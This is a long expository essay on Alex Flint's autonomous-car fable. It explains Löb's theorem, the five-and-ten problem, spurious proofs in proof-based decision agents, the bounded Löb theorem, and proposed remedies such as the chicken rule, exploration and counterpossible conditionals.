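# Alex Flint's "Agency and the unreliable autonomous car": Löb's theorem, the five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle

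## Löb's theorem and agents that decide by proof

Alex Flint's *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* (2021) is a fable about a self-driving car that chooses its route by searching for logical proofs of what will happen on each road. The fast road reaches the destination by 1pm and the slow road by 2pm. The car's goal is to arrive early, but it takes the slow road, even though every step in its reasoning is valid. Flint wrote the fable to explain the five-and-ten problem, an older puzzle in which an agent that can take either $5 or $10 proves that taking the $10 is worse. Both stories depend on Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, and on the rule in formal logic that an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

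### The logician's "if"

In formal logic, "if A then B" is a material implication, which is false only when A is true and B is false.

| A | B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In classical logic, an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. On a day when Anna stays in bed, "if Anna catches the eight o'clock train, she arrives by noon" is therefore true regardless of the timetable, and so is "if Anna catches the eight o'clock train, she arrives before it departs". In ordinary speech, a person who wonders what would happen if Anna caught the train is asking about a counterfactual, a statement of what would follow from something that may not in fact occur. The answer to that question depends heavily on the timetable.

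Several readers of Flint's post had trouble with this step. One objected that the car could have used it to conclude that pigs will fly. It could have, and Flint agreed that this was the crux. The convention that a false premise implies anything does little harm in mathematics, where people mostly prove an implication to use it when its premise holds. It looks odder when people reason from a premise that logic rules out. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, gives the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can picture how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and that picture seems sound even if the claim is later proved false. But if the claim is false, it implies every conclusion, so formal logic cannot rank that picture above any other.

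### Truth and provability

Löb's theorem applies to theories, meaning axioms and rules for proving things, that include basic arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a theory can express facts about its own proofs. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so each can have a code number, and "n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m" becomes a relation between numbers that a computer can check. The statement □P means "some number is the code of a proof of P". Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of his textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, that this notation is slightly misleading, because □P contains P's code number and not P itself.

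Assuming P is different from assuming □P. Suppose a machine searches through all proofs and rings a bell if it finds one of P, where P is some claim about prime numbers. If we assume P, we can't conclude that the bell will ring, since a true claim may lack a proof. If we assume □P, we can conclude that the bell will ring, but the theory cannot in general go on to conclude P. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory proves "□P implies P" only when it also proves P, although we might expect it to prove this implication for every P.

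### The theorem and its proof

**Löb's theorem.** If a theory proves "□P implies P", then it proves P.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Kurt Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that no consistent theory of the relevant kind proves it. Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, □H, can be proved. The theory proves "□H implies H", so by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

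The argument needs three facts about □, which logicians call the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions:

- **P1.** If the theory proves A, it proves □A. (Checking a given proof is a finite computation, and the theory can carry it out.)
- **P2.** The theory proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (Put the two proofs end to end and add B as a last line.)
- **P3.** The theory proves □A → □□A. (This is P1 again, formalised inside the theory, and by Schwarz's estimate it takes about a dozen tedious pages.)

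It also needs the diagonal lemma, a general method for building sentences that refer to themselves by way of their code numbers. The lemma supplies a sentence ψ that the theory proves equivalent to "□ψ implies P". Now suppose that the theory proves □P → P. Then it proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma
2. ψ → (□ψ → P), from 1
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), from 2 by P1
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), from 3 by P2
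5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from 4 by P2
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by P3
7. □ψ → □P, from 5 and 6
8. □P → P, the supposition
9. □ψ → P, from 7 and 8
10. ψ, from 1 and 9
11. □ψ, from 10 by P1
12. P, from 9 and 11

The first seven lines hold for any P and show that a proof of ψ can always be turned into a proof of P. Line 8 introduces the supposition, which allows us to infer P from "P has a proof". Line 9 is equivalent to ψ, so the theory has proved ψ, and the rest follows.

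Replacing "provable" with "true" turns this argument into Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot define truth. Arithmetic can define provability, though, and supposing □P → P makes provability behave enough like truth for the argument to work.

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets a trap for readers who mistake the theorem for an implication inside the theory, (□P → P) → P. If that implication were provable for every P, "if P has no proof, then P" would follow by propositional logic, and 2 = 1 would be true because it has no proof. The mistake shows up at line 11. P1 allows a box in front of something the theory has proved, but the proof of ψ relied on □P → P. If the theory only assumes □P → P, it has not proved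 ψ, and P1 does not allow a box in front of it. The version that does hold inside the theory is □(□P → P) → □P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction, say 2 + 2 = 5. Since P is false, "□P implies P" amounts to "□P is false", which is the statement that the theory is consistent. If the theory proves that statement, then by Löb's theorem it proves 2 + 2 = 5. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

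Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. This limit gives rise to the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty about trusting one's own reasoning that is separate from the car's problem. The theorem can also be used to get a theory to prove a statement P. If a proof of P would make P true, and the theory can verify this, then the theory will prove P. Nobody can set this up for a claim about prime numbers, because its truth doesn't depend on whether a proof exists. But if P is about the behaviour of an agent that acts on the proofs it finds, both conditions may already hold.

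### Agents inside their world

This is roughly why Löb's theorem appears so often in the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

Most theories of rational choice avoid such self-reference by placing the agent outside the world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast such an agent, Alexei, with an embedded agent, Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and choosing well means finding the input with the best output. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Flint calls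 this division of the world into an agent and an environment, which exchange observations and actions, the agent model. Emmy is playing real life, so she is part of the world she reasons about and acts on. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is too small to hold a full model of the world, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else.

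The five-and-ten problem concerns Emmy's reasoning about herself. Her choice is one more fact about the world, and she will take only one action. Alexei can check what the game returns for each input, but Emmy has no such function, and it is not obvious what it means for the action she takes to be better than one she never takes.

A proof-based agent chooses an action by searching for proofs about what its actions lead to. Vladimir Slepnev set out a simple design in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The world is a program that runs the agent inside it and returns a number, the utility. The agent has its own source code and the world's. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, the world returns U", and then returns the A with the largest U it has found.

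Deciding by proof is attractive because the agent doesn't need to know where in the world it is. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. An agent that holds its opponent's move fixed while varying its own will defect. Its copy will do the same, so each gets 1. The proof-based agent can prove that its payoff is 2 if its program returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", because the same program determines both moves, so it cooperates. When a reader told Flint that deciding by proof was an absurd way to build a car, Flint replied that the procedure can look very compelling and that its complete failure is deeply surprising.

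Another of Flint's readers doubted that anything could contain a model of itself and still have room for other work. A model of every atom would not fit, but a program can contain its own source code, which is enough to reason about what the program does. It can't quote its whole text, because the quotation would have to include itself, so it quotes a template of the text with a gap in it and includes an instruction to fill the gap with the quoted template. Carrying out the instruction produces the complete program. Programmers call this quining. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) uses it to let an agent search for theorems that mention the agent's own code. The diagonal lemma produces ψ in much the same way.

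### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev argued that his agent would not be misled by the implications it proves. Most of them have false premises, since the agent takes only one action. But the agent acts on the implication with the highest utility, which makes its premise true, so the agent must receive that utility.

The argument is correct, but it covers only the winning implication. A commenter on the 2010 post showed how the others could go wrong. Suppose action 1 yields 1000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent believes "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5". It takes action 2 and gets 5 instead of 1000. Both beliefs are then true, the first because its premise is false. The commenter was worried about agents that assign probabilities to such statements, and wrongly thought that agents restricted to proofs were safe.

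In the simplest form of the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and values only money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent searches for a proof of what each action pays and takes the $10 by default if it finds none. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10. The theory can prove facts about the agent's code, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true (□P implies P). By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves P itself, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

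The proof is valid and P is true, but the proof is spurious, meaning that it gives an action a bad outcome only because the agent does not take that action. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, writes that the truth of such an implication does not come from any relationship between the universe and agents that take the action. More thought does not help the agent, because the proof contains no error to find. Experience does not help either, as long as the agent never tries the $10.

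The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives two informal versions of the problem, the first of which is better. In the first, the agent supposes that it will take the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, and infers that $5 must be the larger sum. This is close to the Löbian argument. In the second, the agent proves that it will never take the $5, notes that anything follows from a falsehood, deduces that taking the $5 would bring an enormous payoff, and takes the $5. This agent has proved something false about itself, so its theory must be unsound. The Löbian argument is more troubling because it works even when the theory is sound.

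Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein as the first person to point out that spurious proofs threaten updateless decision theory (UDT), the family of theories to which these agents belong. In UDT, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Others asked for a formal version of the problem, and Slepnev gave one in March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In that example, a second program provides the agent with a valid proof that leads it to take 5 instead of 10. Flint's car finds the proof through its own search, without a second program.

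## How the car proves that it should take the slow road

The car in Flint's fable reasons from a map of the road network and an accurate model of its own decision procedure. Flint guesses that its designers wanted it to take its own driving into account. If the car turned left quickly and right slowly, for example, a route with few right turns would suit it best, and it could work this out by examining its own program. It chooses a route as follows:

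1. List the possible routes. On the day of the story these are FAST and SLOW.
2. List the possible arrival times, which are 1pm, 2pm and 3pm.
3. List every sentence of the form "if the car takes FAST it arrives at this time, and if it takes SLOW it arrives at that time". With three times for each route, there are nine sentences.
4. Shuffle the nine sentences into a random order.
5. Go down the list. For each sentence, search for a proof of it from the car's model of the world, trying proofs of up to one million characters (step 5a). On finding a proof, stop and take the route with the earliest time in that sentence (step 5b).

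The car searches for proofs in an ordinary loop. It checks a proof by checking that each line follows from earlier ones, which doesn't require running its own program. The search therefore avoids the endless recursion that one reader suspected because the car reasons about its own reasoning.

The car acts on the first proof it finds. On the map, FAST arrives at 1pm and SLOW at 2pm, so the sentence with those two times has a short proof, and a car that finds that proof first takes FAST. However, a different sentence may come earlier in the list.

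### The derivation

In the story, the shuffle happens to put this sentence at the top:

**P:** If the car takes FAST it arrives at 3pm, and if it takes SLOW it arrives at 2pm.

The car looks for a proof of P. It begins by assuming □P, that a proof of P exists, and works out what would follow. For now, let's ignore the length limit and suppose that the car finds any proof there is. The argument has three premises:

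- **Algorithm.** P is first in the list, and if the car finds a proof of the first sentence, it takes the route with the earliest time in that sentence.
- **Map.** If the car takes SLOW, it arrives at 2pm.
- **One route.** If the car takes SLOW, it does not take FAST.

The derivation then runs:

1. □P (assumption)
2. The car finds a proof of P before it considers any other sentence (from 1, algorithm)
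3. The car takes SLOW, because 2pm is earlier than 3pm (from 2, algorithm)
4. The car arrives at 2pm (from 3, map)
5. If the car takes SLOW, it arrives at 2pm (from 4)
6. The car does not take FAST (from 3, one route)
7. If the car takes FAST, it arrives at 3pm (from 6, because an implication with a false "if" part is true)
8. P (from 5 and 7)
9. □P → P (from 1 to 8, dropping the assumption)

Line 5 could have come directly from the map, but line 7 is odd because nothing about the fast road supports an arrival at 3pm.

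The theory has now proved "□P implies P", so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The car finds the proof, takes the slow road and arrives at 2pm, an hour later than it could have.

Flint's narrator says that P is false, since the fast road would get the car there by 1pm. That is right if P is a counterfactual, but as a material implication P is true, because the car never takes the fast road. The car can also prove from its map that if it takes the fast road, it arrives at 1pm. This does not contradict P, because the two statements together imply only that the car does not take the fast road, which is true.

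### The nine sentences in first place

Flint works through only one ordering of the list, but his rules also determine the result for most of the others. The table below is calculated from those rules and does not appear in his post. It gives the result when each of the nine sentences comes first in the list. The sentence that gives 3pm for FAST and 2pm for SLOW is written (3,2). The "No proof" results depend on the theory being consistent.

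| Sentence (FAST, SLOW) | Route the car would take on proving it | Time for that route in the sentence | Time for that route on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | FAST | 1pm | 1pm | car takes FAST |
| (1,3) | FAST | 1pm | 1pm | car takes FAST |
| (3,2) | SLOW | 2pm | 2pm | car takes SLOW |
| (2,1) | SLOW | 1pm | 2pm | no proof |
| (2,3) | FAST | 2pm | 1pm | no proof |
| (3,1) | SLOW | 1pm | 2pm | no proof |
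| (3,3) | tie | 3pm | 1pm or 2pm | no proof |
| (1,1) | tie | 1pm | 1pm or 2pm | FAST if ties go to FAST, otherwise no proof |
| (2,2) | tie | 2pm | 1pm or 2pm | SLOW if ties go to SLOW, otherwise no proof |

Whether the car can prove a sentence depends only on the time the sentence gives for the route the car would take if it proved it. If that time agrees with the map, the derivation above works with the names changed, and it follows by Löb's theorem that the sentence has a proof. If the time disagrees with the map, a proof would make the theory inconsistent. Suppose the theory proved (2,1). It would then also prove that (2,1) has a proof, and hence that the car takes SLOW and arrives at 2pm. But according to (2,1), a car that takes SLOW arrives at 1pm.

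The last two rows stay open because Flint gives no rule for ties.

The sentence (1,2) follows from the map alone, without Löb's theorem. The proof of (1,3) is as spurious as the proof of (3,2), since "if the car takes SLOW it arrives at 3pm" holds only because the car does not take SLOW. Here the spurious proof happens to lead the car to choose the right road, so an engineer who watched only the car's choices would notice nothing wrong.

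If the first sentence has no proof, the car moves on to the next. Line 2 of the derivation relied on P being first, so for a later sentence the car also has to reason about the earlier searches.

Sometimes this is easy, for example when (2,1) comes first and (3,2) second. Assume that (3,2) has a proof. If (2,1) has a proof too, the car stops there and takes SLOW. Otherwise it reaches (3,2) and also takes SLOW. The remaining lines follow as before.

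Now suppose (2,3) comes first and (3,2) second. A proof of (2,3) would send the car down FAST. Given the map, (3,2) implies that the car does not take FAST, so any proof of (3,2) would also give a proof that (2,3) is unprovable. If the theory is consistent, (2,3) has no proof, but the theory cannot prove this. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including (2,3), so a proof that (2,3) is unprovable would be a proof of consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. In this order, a car without a length limit therefore never proves (3,2). It continues down the list until some other sentence puts it on the fast road, at the latest (1,2), which can always be proved from the map.

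### Readers' objections

Flint was about 85% confident that the technical argument was correct, but a commenter called JBlack found a mistake in it. In the original version of step 5a, the car searched for a proof that the sentence was *consistent with* its model of the world. A proof that P is consistent with a theory shows that the theory plus P yields no contradiction, so the theory alone yields none either. The car would therefore have proved its own theory consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if the theory is consistent. In that case, the original car would have found no proof for any of the nine sentences and never chosen a road. If its theory were inconsistent, it might have found a proof, but it would then be unsurprising for the car to take the wrong road.

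Flint accepted the point, called the change significant, and rewrote the step as a search for a proof of the sentence itself. Later parts of the story still describe the search the old way, which can confuse new readers.

JBlack also thought that the car's logic was unsound, because step 5 seemed to give the car an extra rule of inference that let it believe anything it had shown to be consistent. Such a rule would be disastrous, because for any consistent theory that extends PA there is a sentence G such that the theory is consistent with G and also with "not G". Flint replied that the car has no such rule. It gets from □P to P through facts about what it does when it finds a proof, and this works only for sentences like P, which the car makes true when it finds a proof of them.

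JBlack found the new version much better but still wondered whether the car was confusing "P has a proof" with "in some hypothetical situation, my rules could find a proof of P". The distinction matters because Löb's theorem applies only if □ refers to proofs in the same theory that the car uses for its search. The fable seems to meet this condition because the car uses a single model of the world for both, although Flint never writes the theory out.

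Another reader said that Flint had dropped a condition, and that the car could conclude only "if the car takes SLOW, then if it takes FAST it arrives at 3pm", not line 7 on its own. This would be right if line 7 stood alone, but lines 2 to 8 all assume □P, and line 3 has already derived from that assumption that the car takes SLOW. Line 9 states the assumption explicitly in "□P implies P". The same reader observed that the argument makes P equivalent to "the car takes SLOW" without proving either. That is true of the argument before it applies Löb's theorem, which then proves P.

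A third reader objected to line 7 because "not A" and "not A or B" are not equivalent. The step is still valid, because it only infers the second from the first. For example, if it is not raining, then it is not raining or today is Tuesday. The reader later suggested that the error was in step 3, which leaves out the assumption that the car takes only one route. But the car's model contains that assumption, and line 6 depends on it. Adding it to the nine sentences would not make the bad proof any harder to find.

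### The million-character limit

JBlack's remaining objection, and the hardest to answer, is that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while the car stops searching at one million characters. Flint agreed that the limited case was "a bit more finicky" and pointed to work by the mathematician Andrew Critch, but added that he had not looked into it very much.

The gap is at line 2. If the shortest proof of P had two million characters, □P would be true, but the car would still not find a proof. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". With k equal to one million, the car can establish □ₖP → P, but Löb's theorem requires the stronger statement □P → P. In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch points out that the ordinary theorem does not apply even to a program that searches proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

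Critch (2019) closed the gap in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) state this version in a form that applies to the car. They checked their proof in Lean, a computer language for verifying mathematics.

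**Bounded Löb theorem.** Let P[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose that, for some number k₁, the theory proves "for every k above k₁, □ₖP[k] implies P[k]". Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k above k₂, the theory proves P[k] in at most k characters.

To use the theorem, we need a family of cars, one for each length limit k. Let P[k] be the sentence P about the car with limit k, and let P[k] come first in that car's list. This car can find exactly those proofs that have at most k characters, so lines 1 to 9 remain valid for every k when □ₖ replaces □. By the theorem, every car whose limit k is above the threshold finds a proof of P[k] and takes the slow road.

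The reason is roughly that a proof about the car with limit k has to mention k, and writing a number down takes few characters. One million, for example, has only twenty binary digits. As the limit rises, the proof grows very slowly while the space allowed for it grows as fast as the limit, so eventually the proof fits. For the same reason, the version of the theorem in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) works even when the space allowed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of k.

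Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will cooperate. In several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in total what happens when this program plays against itself. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the program would find no proof and would defect. For large k it actually cooperates, because of Löb's theorem, which is also the reason for the car's mistake. Critch concluded in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that infinite computing resources do not cause this kind of behaviour.

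The limit does change the case in which (2,3) comes first and (3,2) second. Without a limit, the theory could never prove that the search for (2,3) fails, but with one it can, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. The proof of failure may still be too long for the car to find. Duclaux and colleagues show that some failed searches have no proof of failure within the same limit. For others, whether such a proof exists depends on how many characters a theory needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length n or less. The logician Pavel Pudlák studies this question in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). The known lower bound is n raised to some small positive power, and Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether about n characters are enough. A short proof of (3,2) in second place would give such a result, so nobody yet knows whether the car would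 find one.

When (3,2) comes first, as in the story, the only doubt is whether one million is above the threshold, and nobody knows this either. The theorem shows that a threshold exists without giving its value, which depends on the notation for proofs and on the size of the car's program and map. To prove the theorem, Duclaux and colleagues had to bound how long a proof the theory needs to verify another proof. Their bound grows as the sixteenth power of the length of the verified proof. This is good enough for very large limits but doesn't help with one million, because even for a proof of twenty symbols, twenty to the sixteenth power is about 6.6 × 10²⁰. The proof actually needed may be far shorter, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for a pair of programs that cooperate by proof as an open problem.

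The car's limit of one million characters is about 200 pages, based on Critch and colleagues' estimate that a billion characters would fill around 200,000. A fully formal argument about the car's own program, its map and the theory's ability to check proofs may well be longer than that. But nothing else in the fable depends on the number, so Flint could replace "one million characters" with "a sufficiently large number of characters" and the car would still take the slow road.

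## What went wrong: four diagnoses and their remedies

Every step in the car's proof is valid, so correcting its logic won't put it on the fast road. People disagree about what has to change instead. Some blame the decision to choose a route by proof at all. Others blame the logician's "if", the car's knowledge of its own program, or the agent model.

### Choosing by proof

Several of Flint's readers thought the fable showed only that its engineers had built something silly. One asked why this mistake was more relevant than any other programming error. Flint partly agrees. His most direct advice is not to build cars like this one, and he mentions the obvious alternative of estimating each route's arrival time from its distance and traffic, then taking the route with the earliest. Such a car never reasons about its own program, so the problem with Löb's theorem does not arise.

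This is surely right as advice about cars. But Flint defended the fable on the grounds that proving what each action leads to, and then picking the best, looks like a compelling procedure. If the procedure is silly, we should be able to say which part is. Two natural precautions do not help.

One precaution is to check every proof before acting on it, as the agent in Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* does. A second program, Q, gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best available, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works the problem out itself. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds one of X.

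The Löbian argument from the five-and-ten problem now applies to X. If X has a proof, Q finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof, so the agent gets 5 after checking everything it was given.

The other precaution is to try short proofs first. This works in the plain five-and-ten problem, where "taking the $10 pays $10" has a very short proof. Slepnev's reply is to put a long and complicated computation before the payment of 10. A genuine proof that taking the 10 is better then has to work through the computation, while the spurious proof can ignore that branch of the program and stays about the same length. The spurious proof can therefore be the shorter one, and an agent could find it without any malicious Q. Slepnev adds that if the long branch pays 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the correct action because of a spurious proof.

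Giving up proof search can also make cooperation harder. Levine describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if its opponent's source code matches its own byte for byte. It therefore defects against a program that does the same thing but is formatted differently or written in another programming language. Programs that search for proofs about each other can cooperate without being copies, and a defector cannot exploit them.

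In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant are interested in the problem because it is unclear how an agent should work out the consequences of an action, even when it knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger pile of money. They say their interest does not come from a worry about future machines inferring their own actions.

### The wrong conditional

The car's engineers presumably wanted to know what would happen on each road, but they wrote down a material implication. The remedy would be to write down the right conditional, but nobody agrees on what it is. For a car with a fixed program and a known map, "the car takes FAST" contradicts what follows from the program, so a conditional that begins with it has a logically impossible "if" part. Soares and Fallenstein call such a conditional a counterpossible.

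David Lewis set out an influential account of ordinary counterfactuals in 1973. Roughly, "if A, then B" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every conditional that begins with A is true, and the account does no better than material implication. Timothy Williamson defends this result, while others reject it. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent addition to the dispute and cites both sides.

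Computer scientists more often use causal intervention, a method Judea Pearl developed. It represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows into the agent's action, sets the action by hand and traces what follows. If the car's action is set to FAST, the map gives the right answer, 1pm.

Soares and Fallenstein have two complaints about this method. An accurate description of an agent would be in terms of transistors or particles, and may have no single node that is "the action". The method also fails in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If the copy cooperates with probability p, intervening on the agent's own move leaves p unchanged. With the same payoffs as before, the method values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so the agent defects, even though the copy runs the same program and must make the same move.

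They therefore consider intervening on the algorithm, so that every copy of it changes at once. But then the agent has to recognise its algorithm wherever it runs, even if the code is in another language or deliberately obscured. The agent also has to decide how much the change affects programs that only loosely resemble the algorithm, such as an opponent that acts on an imperfect model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for this in 2015 and were not sure the question was meaningful.

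A later proposal avoids the impossible "if". The agent considers what happens when the world runs with a modified agent in its place, rather than what follows if its own program returns FAST. The modified agent returns FAST in this situation and otherwise behaves as before, so there is no false premise from which to derive a spurious proof. The car would prove from its map that the FAST version arrives at 1pm and the SLOW version at 2pm, and it would take the fast road.

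One commenter agreed that this works for the five-and-ten problem but said it is basically causal intervention again, and so might fail on the harder problems people designed proof-based agents to solve, such as the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell two junctions apart. The proposer replied that the aim was only to get extremely easy decisions right, and hoped to extend the method. The proposer also conceded that such an agent would defect against a program that cooperates only if doing so makes the other side cooperate. Every modified agent returns a fixed move, which the program's cooperation cannot change, so the program does not cooperate with any of them.

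Benson-Tilsen had considered almost the same idea in 2014. He noted that in his simple worlds an agent could evaluate other programs in its own place and get every payoff right. He set the idea aside because he wanted to understand agents that recognise copies of themselves by deduction. The main trade-off seems to be that the substitution fixes the car but, on its own, gives up this ability, which made deciding by proof attractive.

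A less drastic remedy is to keep material implication and discard the spurious cases. A reader of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) suggested calling an implication silly if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part or to prove its "then" part outright. Slepnev replied that he could create a Löbian problem for any such test by adjusting the theory to make some proofs longer than others.

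### Too much self-knowledge

The car's derivation relies on P coming first in its list. Benson-Tilsen found that the five-and-ten argument needs something similar, because the agent has to know in what order it would find proofs if they existed. He concluded that this kind of self-knowledge seems dangerous.

The best-known remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action that it proves it will not take. Vladimir Nesov had stated the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev built it into the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the agent can use an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof.

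Flint does not give his car this rule. If he did, the car would check, before turning to its list, whether its theory proves that it will not take FAST, and if so it would take FAST. It would then do the same for SLOW. If the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it proves neither statement, because the car would respond to a proof by making the proved statement false.

Now consider P. Together with the map it implies that the car does not take FAST, and the theory cannot prove that, so P has no proof either. The same reasoning rules out every sentence with a wrong time for either road. Only the sentence with 1pm for FAST and 2pm for SLOW is left, and the car takes the fast road. (If the searches have length limits, the preliminary search must allow slightly longer proofs than the main one, since getting from P to "the car does not take FAST" takes a few extra lines.)

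Benson-Tilsen asked which other search strategies would work as well. His agents have the same imaginary device. For each action, an agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that the theory proves will result. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The true payoff of every action is provable.

He first showed that the payoff an agent records for an action must be either the true payoff or the first one the agent asked about. If the theory proves a false payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent will not take that action. It therefore proves every payoff for that action, so the agent gets a "yes" to its first question.

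So it matters a lot which question the agent asks first. Suppose it first asks about $0 for the $10 bill and about $5 for the $5 bill. If the theory proved that the agent leaves the $10, the agent would record $0 for the $10 and $5 for the $5, and would leave the $10. By Löb's theorem, the theory does prove that the agent leaves the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

This cannot happen if the agent checks the best possible payoff first for every action. If it proved that it will not take the $10, it would record the highest payoff for the $10. It would then either take the $10, contradicting the proof, or take the $5 because it had proved, falsely, that the $5 also pays the maximum. Neither can happen if the theory is sound. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen showed that no other order guarantees the best action when the agent knows only the actions and possible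 payoffs.

The result covers only a narrow class of agents in fully predictable worlds. Benson-Tilsen calls it a small piece of evidence that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to cripple their self-knowledge. He does not much like the remedy, because an agent with the chicken rule deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

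The protection also extends only to the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a search that starts from the best outcome and use it to advise another program that always returns "Low". High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. The theory proves that the program does not return "Med", so it also proves that if the program returned "Med", the payoff would be 3. A search that tries "Med" before "High" therefore recommends "Med". If the proof were about the agent itself, the agent's own action would falsify it, but that action cannot change what the other program returns.

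An agent that reasons with probabilities has further problems. If it is certain it will not take the $10, it gives that action probability zero, and it would have to divide by zero to calculate the expected payoff of taking it. If the agent is slightly uncertain, it can do the calculation, but the answer can still be unreasonable. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because in that case it would be insane. If this is why the agent always goes left, something is wrong with its reasoning.

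A more practical idea is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent try every action now and then, at moments it cannot predict. One way to implement it closely resembles the chicken rule, in that an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. A car that did this over many trips would sometimes take the fast road and find out that it arrives at 1pm. Random exploration therefore looks like a good remedy when the choice is between roads.

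Random exploration does less well when others can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer is an amazing judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. Stealing as a rare random act may turn out well, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. Stealing as a normal policy is a bad idea, because the interviewer would see that the applicant is untrustworthy. The explorer learns what happens when it steals unpredictably, which is the wrong information for deciding whether to be a thief. Copies of an agent have a similar problem. Slepnev observed that random exploration gives the intended result only if the copies' random choices are correlated. If one copy defects at random while the other cooperates as usual, the defector gets 3 and learns that defecting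 is better.

### The agent model, from inside and outside

Flint suspects instead, at the end of the fable, that the trouble "has something to do with the way the agent model was used", but he leaves the topic for later. The promised sequel does not seem to have appeared. In a later comment, collected in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, he called his critique of the agent model his central critique of current discussion of AI and said that much follow-up work was needed.

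The best guide to what Flint had in mind is *Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021), an essay from April 2021, before the fable. In it, he objects to the assumption that an agent follows a fixed policy while only its environment changes. He accepts that this is reasonable for a program that plays Atari games, or for a robot vacuum cleaner. But people change, and a machine that infers human values from behaviour on the assumption that those values are fixed will misread a growing child. A machine that applies the assumption to itself may fail to foresee that an action will alter its own decision procedure, and may be unable to make sense of a human's attempt to correct that procedure. Flint does not think it is enough to let a few actions modify the policy, and he argues that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer apply. He would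 prefer to replace the agent model entirely.

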